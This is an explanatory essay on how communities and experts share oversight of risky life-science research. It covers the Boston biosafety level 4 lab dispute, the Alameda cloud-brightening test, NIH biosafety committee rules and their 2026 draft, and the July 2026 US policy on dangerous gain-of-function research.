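Cambridge still forbids recombinant DNA work that needs biosafety level 4. Boston, across the river, has a level 4 laboratory, but it took about 15 years to open. In 2003 the NIH agreed to help pay for it on Boston University's medical campus, in a crowded part of the city near many poor and minority neighbourhoods. Residents asked why anyone would study viruses like Ebola there instead of somewhere remote. Their doubts grew when they learned of the university's 2004 tularaemia cases, which it had been slow to report.

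Some residents sued, and a state judge ruled in 2006 that the environmental review was inadequate. The state's highest court agreed the next year. Meanwhile, the NIH had drafted a further assessment, which concluded that the laboratory would be no more dangerous in Boston than at a suburban or rural site. Massachusetts asked the National Research Council, which advises governments on science, to check the assessment.

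The council's panel reported in November 2007 that the draft was not sound and credible. It found that the NIH had not worked out the worst cases properly and had concentrated on pathogens that do not spread easily between people. Population density predictably made little difference in such a model, because the number of people near a patient matters less when a disease hardly spreads. The panel also found too little information to compare the three sites. It did not conclude that the laboratory was unsafe, and it acknowledged that other cities had laboratories of this kind.

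The residents had asked a sensible question that the official experts had answered badly, but other experts had to show what was wrong with the answer. The residents' lawsuits and protests gave officials a reason to get that second opinion. The NIH then commissioned a much longer assessment, published in 2012, which covered 13 pathogens and again found the risk to the public very low. The courts accepted the assessment, Boston's health commission approved level 4 research in late 2017, and the work began the following year.

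No outbreak is known to have started at the laboratory. That is reassuring about common accidents, but a few years of operation cannot reveal much about rare ones. Opponents could also correctly point out that research was delayed only because officials had done the first assessments poorly, and supporters could correctly reply that the final conclusion was much the same as the original one.

The laboratory was in the news again in October 2022, when its scientists posted results from experiments on an altered coronavirus. The NIH wanted to know why nobody had consulted it beforehand. The university replied that its own biosafety committee and the city's health commission had approved the work and that it had no duty to clear the experiments with the agency. Years of public argument had produced a local review system, but people outside Boston still asked whether local approval was enough.

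### Alameda: a council rejects a test its consultants found safe

In April 2024, researchers from the University of Washington began testing a sprayer on the deck of the USS *Hornet*, a retired aircraft carrier that is now a museum in Alameda, California. The machine turned salt water into a mist of tiny particles. Some scientists hope that spraying such particles into clouds over the ocean would make the clouds reflect more sunlight and cool the Earth. The test was too small to affect the weather. The researchers wanted to learn how the particles behaved in outdoor air.

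City officials had not known about the test in advance, and the mayor learned of it from a newspaper. The city told the researchers to stop while consultants examined the danger. The consultants found no measurable risk to the health of people nearby, since the spray was much like the salt in ordinary sea air. But in June the council voted unanimously against letting the test resume.

The council members were deciding whether the mist would harm residents, whether their city should host an early step towards changing the climate, and whether to cooperate with people who had not told them about it. If harm to residents had been the only question, their decision would have been poor, because they had an expert answer and no comparable evidence against it. But the air quality consultants had no special authority on the other two questions.

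Later reporting gave the council's distrust some support. In 2025, Politico's E&E News published records showing that the researchers and their backers had already discussed a much larger test, over thousands of square miles of ocean. That test would have needed its own approval, and the plan for it did not make the Alameda mist dangerous, but residents might reasonably have wanted to hear about it before the first machine was switched on.

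The council's decision also deprived the researchers of a chance to harmlessly collect data that could have shown whether cloud brightening works at all. Opponents of the technology would benefit from that knowledge as much as its supporters. If the council distrusted the organizers, it could have asked for public results, an independent observer and a promise that any larger test would need separate permission. The Cambridge board handled its doubts this way, but it had four months and no other task, while the Alameda council had several weeks and other city business to attend to.

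### The outside members of biosafety committees

The national rules came to require that local people help oversee laboratories. Any American institution with NIH money for recombinant DNA research must have an institutional biosafety committee, which reviews the experiments before they begin. The current rule, as quoted by the University of Kansas Medical Center, requires at least five members who together have the expertise to assess the research. At least two must have no other connection to the institution and represent the surrounding community's interest in health and the environment.

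The two outsiders the rule requires can be experts. A retired microbiologist who lives nearby could take one of the seats, and so could a safety officer from another university. The required number also stays at two however large the committee is. Two outsiders make up 40% of a committee of five but only 10% of a committee of 20, where the other members could outvote them on every experiment.

In August 2026 the NIH published a draft policy that would replace these rules. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) keeps the minimum of five members and the two outsiders, and specifies that the outsiders must be voting members. But it drops "collectively" from the expertise requirement and asks for at least five members who have "appropriate expertise, experience, and the capability" to assess the research. Read literally, this would exclude laypeople from any committee with only five members. An institution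 could avoid the problem by appointing more people, but the NIH could fix it for all institutions by restoring "collectively".

The current rules cover only research with recombinant or synthetic genetic material, so a committee need not review an experiment on a dangerous natural virus, though it must review many harmless experiments on altered cells. The draft would extend the committees' work to natural microbes that cause human disease, toxins, and prions, the misfolded proteins that cause some brain diseases. It would leave out genetically modified plants.

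The draft would also let committees delegate some approvals to one member or a small group, according to a comparison by NIH (2026). At the moment, the full committee has to approve every experiment that needs its permission. The change would cover several lower-risk kinds of research, including work with well-known cell lines and with unmodified microbes in Risk Group 2, which rarely cause serious disease in healthy adults and for which treatments often exist.

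The draft doesn't require an outside member to take part in a delegated review. The other members would hear of an approval when it was granted and get a full report at their next meeting, by which time the experiment could have started. For natural Risk Group 2 microbes, though, even this would be more review than the NIH requires now. *Salmonella* is in that group, and it caused half of the laboratory infections that Blacksell and colleagues counted, so even low-risk research can lead to accidents. For altered cells and harmless altered microbes, delegation could reduce what the outside members see in advance, but it might also leave them more time for the experiments that matter.

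Under the draft, local people who do not sit on the committee would get more information. Institutions have had to publish the minutes of their biosafety committees since June 2025. They would also have to publish the members' names and every incident report, including reports of minor accidents that they need not send to the NIH. At present, someone who wants an incident report may have to request it under freedom of information law. Reports and minutes would stay online for at least five years. The draft encourages institutions to open committee meetings to the public but does not require them to.

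A new national centre would also collect confidential reports of near misses. The NIH could not use these reports to punish an institution unless the incident had infected someone or released a pathogen into the environment. This arrangement closely resembles the aviation system that Ritterson and Casagrande wanted biologists to copy. The reports could supply some of the figures that Gryphon's analysts lacked, if laboratories trust the promise of limited punishment enough to send them in.

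Before writing the draft, the NIH held six regional listening sessions and received over 200 comments, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*. Recordings of the sessions drew more than 4,000 views. These figures don't separate ordinary residents from researchers and safety officers. The agency had planned to publish the final policy in autumn 2026, according to the slides in NIH's *Biosafety Modernization Initiative* (2026). Comments closed on 19 October, and the agency was still considering the draft in mid-November. The final policy would take effect six months after publication, so the present rules will last well into 2027.

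### The specialists required by the July 2026 policy

The government's separate policy on the most dangerous research gives the public a smaller formal role. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) forbids federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The term covers research on a biological agent that seeks, achieves or has a "substantial risk" of achieving any of seven outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or infect new hosts, if the result could seriously harm society. The policy would almost certainly bar the NIH from funding Fouchier's and Kawaoka's ferret experiments today.

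Research that "could potentially" have such an outcome falls into a second category. The government may fund it, but only after several people have examined it:

1. The scientist who leads the project decides whether it might fall into either category and confirms the decision in writing.
2. If it might, she and a committee at her institution, called an institutional review entity, write a first analysis of the risks and benefits.
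3. If a federal agency is considering the project for funding, they write a full assessment and a plan for preventing the prohibited outcomes.
4. A single federal review body studies these documents and makes a recommendation, normally within 90 days.
5. The funding agency decides.

The institution's committee must have at least five members with enough expertise in the life sciences to review such research. The policy encourages but does not require institutions to include local people and members of the biosafety committee. Members must have no conflict of interest with the research they review, but they write the assessment with the scientist proposing the experiment, who may be their colleague. Osterholm's 2012 objection that specialists were judging their own kind of work therefore applies here too, although the federal body provides an outside check.

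The policy calls that body an "independent third-party" reviewer. Federal agencies that fund research will create it, and its members will be officials and specialists from 13 listed areas, including microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, cybersecurity, law enforcement and ethics. This mix suits the question better than a panel of virologists would, but the list doesn't include anyone who represents the people at risk.

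The body must name its members, confirm that they have no conflicts of interest and publish a yearly report on its recommendations. Each year, it may also check up to a quarter of the cases in which scientists declared that their work fell into neither category. These checks matter because the process starts with a scientist's opinion of her own project. In a survey by Greene and colleagues, few life scientists thought about misuse as often as they believed a typical colleague should.

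The policy's definitions also depend on specialist judgement. Research "has the potential" for an outcome if people with relevant scientific expertise would generally expect it with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes outcomes that experts consider possible but highly unlikely. An experiment with a one in 1,000 chance of creating a more transmissible virus might therefore not be reviewed, however many people the virus could kill. Someone who multiplies probabilities by deaths, as Klotz did, would want to know the possible death toll before ignoring that chance.

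The NIH's August draft would require enhanced biosafety level 3, the level at which Fouchier and Kawaoka worked, and an occupational health plan for work with H5N1 strains that spread through the air between mammals. The draft is compatible with the July policy because a laboratory could study such a virus without making it more dangerous, or with private money. The July policy does not ban privately funded gain-of-function research, and the government acknowledges in a footnote that stopping it would take a new law. The Cambridge board had complained of a similar gap in 1977.

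### Missed deadlines

The July policy gave agencies until 18 October 2026 to create the federal review body and until 17 November 2026 to issue guidance to institutions. Institutions have until 16 January 2027 to form their own committees. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) states that projects already flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until both the guidance and the review body exist.

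Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for its researchers, has entries up to 16 November. It mentions no NIH guidance on the July policy and no working review body, and it describes the flagged research as still paused. No announcement of the body's members had been found by early December. If the agencies had not acted in the meantime, the review body, which is the policy's main safeguard, had not yet reviewed anything, and research that might be permissible had been on hold since 2025.

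The policy's text may have added to the confusion. One passage gives agencies 180 days to issue guidance, while another gives them 120. One passage requires a review committee only at institutions whose federally funded research might be dangerous, while another requires one at every institution with any federal money for the life sciences, which would include many that have never handled a dangerous pathogen. Administrators can see these contradictions without understanding virology, but they need to know before January which requirements apply.

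### The government's case and its critics

The government argues that earlier rules were weak and that taxpayers should not pay for experiments that could endanger them. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the US health secretary, said in his department's announcement that the government had a duty to protect Americans. The department also defends the switch from using a list of pathogens to judging experiments by their possible consequences. It has a point, since a list cannot include a pathogen that nobody has discovered or made yet.

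NIH director Bhattacharya wrote in an opinion article that some research is too risky to pursue at all, according to Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026). He has also urged scientists to weigh the risks and benefits of every experiment, whether or not it counts as high-risk. The government hopes the new review body will help "restore public trust" in research, according to *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from ASPR, the health department's preparedness office. A published membership list and yearly reports might help. The public would have more reason to trust the body if its reports explained why it had recommended each project, with dangerous details removed.

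Marc Lipsitch, now at Stanford, has wanted tighter control of this research for more than a decade. In May 2025 he cautiously welcomed the order behind the policy, the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health reported. But he thinks officials could carry out the finished policy in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). His criticism is more credible because he would be expected to favour strict rules. Gigi Gronvall, the biosecurity researcher who studied the 1977 flu with Rozo, went further, telling the same reporter that she thought the policy was meant "to put a chill on all kinds of research" into infectious diseases.

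The ASM called the difference between prohibited and potentially dangerous research ambiguous. The society represents microbiologists and has a stake in where the line is drawn, but readers can check its complaint against the text. The government will never fund an experiment with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, but may fund one that "could potentially" have it. The definitions set no numerical threshold between the two, so a scientist who thinks her experiment has a 5% chance of making a virus more transmissible can't tell from them whether to apply for a review or abandon the idea.

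A scientist who fails to recognize and report prohibited research may lose her funding and be barred from federal money for the life sciences for up to five years. Her institution may face penalties too. The threat of this should discourage people from hiding dangerous work, but it also gives a cautious university a reason to refuse harmless projects that look similar. The previous federal review examined so few proposals that it probably missed some it should have examined, but the new one could include too many harmless projects.

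Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, would rather the government pay for better facilities and training than prohibit research. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, he said a ban could itself be risky because it might stop work that helps to detect, prevent and treat illness. Better training would reduce accidents, but it would not stop an employee from releasing a virus on purpose or settle whether the knowledge was worth the remaining danger.

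Another critic, quoted by Infection Control Today (2026), asked what gap a new committee would fill and "who chooses who sits at the table". The policy leaves it to funding agencies to set up the body but does not explain how they will choose its members, how long members will serve or who can dismiss them. A body of officials and specialists could change its views with each administration, even if every member is well qualified.

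### Separating the reviewer from the funder

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2024), introduced by Rand Paul and Gary Peters, would have created a Life Sciences Research Security Board. Agencies could not have funded high-risk research without the board's approval, whereas the body in the July policy only makes recommendations. The board would have consisted mainly of scientists from outside the government, along with experts in biosafety and national security, with no seats reserved for ordinary citizens. A Senate committee sent an amended version of the bill to the full Senate in December 2024, but that Congress ended without passing it.

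| Body | Members | Places for the community | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biosafety committee, present NIH rules | At least 5, with expertise between them | At least 2 outsiders | Approves or refuses experiments |
| Review entity, July 2026 policy | At least 5 life-science experts | Encouraged | Assesses risks with the scientist |
| Federal review body, July 2026 policy | Officials and specialists | None required | Recommends |
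| Board in the 2024 bill | Mostly scientists from outside government | None required | Approves or refuses funding |

Britain started with more public involvement and later moved towards specialists. In 1976 it created the Genetic Manipulation Advisory Group to examine recombinant DNA experiments. Its members included scientists, trade unionists who spoke for laboratory workers, and people appointed to represent the public interest. The group closed in 1984, after fears about the research had faded.

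Today an organization that wants to alter microbes in a British laboratory must assess the risk and consult a safety committee. It must also notify the Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, and get its consent for the more dangerous work. The law reserves no place on the committee for local residents. But it applies regardless of who funds the experiment, and the regulator does not depend on the success of the research.

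Britain learned the value of separating regulation from funding after an accident. In 2007 foot-and-mouth virus, which infects livestock, escaped from a research site at Pirbright in Surrey, probably through leaking drains, and reached nearby farms. The government department that licensed work with the virus also paid for much of the research there. An official review led by Bill Callaghan recommended moving the licensing to the Health and Safety Executive. The United States still leaves much of the oversight to agencies that fund research, including the NIH, though making a regulator independent would not guarantee that it listened to the public.

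### Whether outside members change decisions

There is little evidence on how much outside members influence biosafety committees. In the past, some committees did little that members could have influenced. In 2004 the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, asked hundreds of American institutions for their committees' minutes. Many could not provide useful minutes, and some committees had seldom or never met. The group was critical of the system, but others could easily check whether minutes were missing.

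Committees that review research on human subjects offer a rough comparison, because American rules have long required them to include a non-scientist and someone from outside the institution. Sengupta and Lo interviewed 32 such members in the San Francisco area for a study published in 2003. Many thought their main contribution was making consent forms understandable to patients. Many also said other members had at times intimidated them or shown them little respect. The members were describing their own influence, so the interviews don't show that committees would have decided differently without them. Biosafety committees don't have consent forms for neighbours to sign, so their outside members lack the task at which non-scientists seem most useful.

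The Cambridge board had several advantages over a typical outside member. It could call its own witnesses, its members had months to learn, and no scientist on the board could outvote them. Two residents who get a stack of technical forms a week before a meeting are in a much weaker position. Institutions could help such members by paying them for their time, giving them an adviser who does not work for the laboratory, and letting them send an experiment back for a second opinion. The Boston case suggests this last power would be especially useful, because once somebody independent had to look for flaws in the risk assessment, the residents did not need to find them themselves.

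The minutes that institutions now publish could supply better evidence. If they record who raised each point, researchers could count how often an outside member's question led the committee to add a safeguard, and check whether specialists on other committees had thought of the same safeguard unprompted. For more convincing evidence, the NIH could run an experiment in which 100 committees review the same ten invented proposals, some with a hidden flaw, and only a randomly chosen half of the committees include their outside members. Comparing the flaws each half found, and the harmless proposals each half refused, would show whether the outside members improved the decisions.
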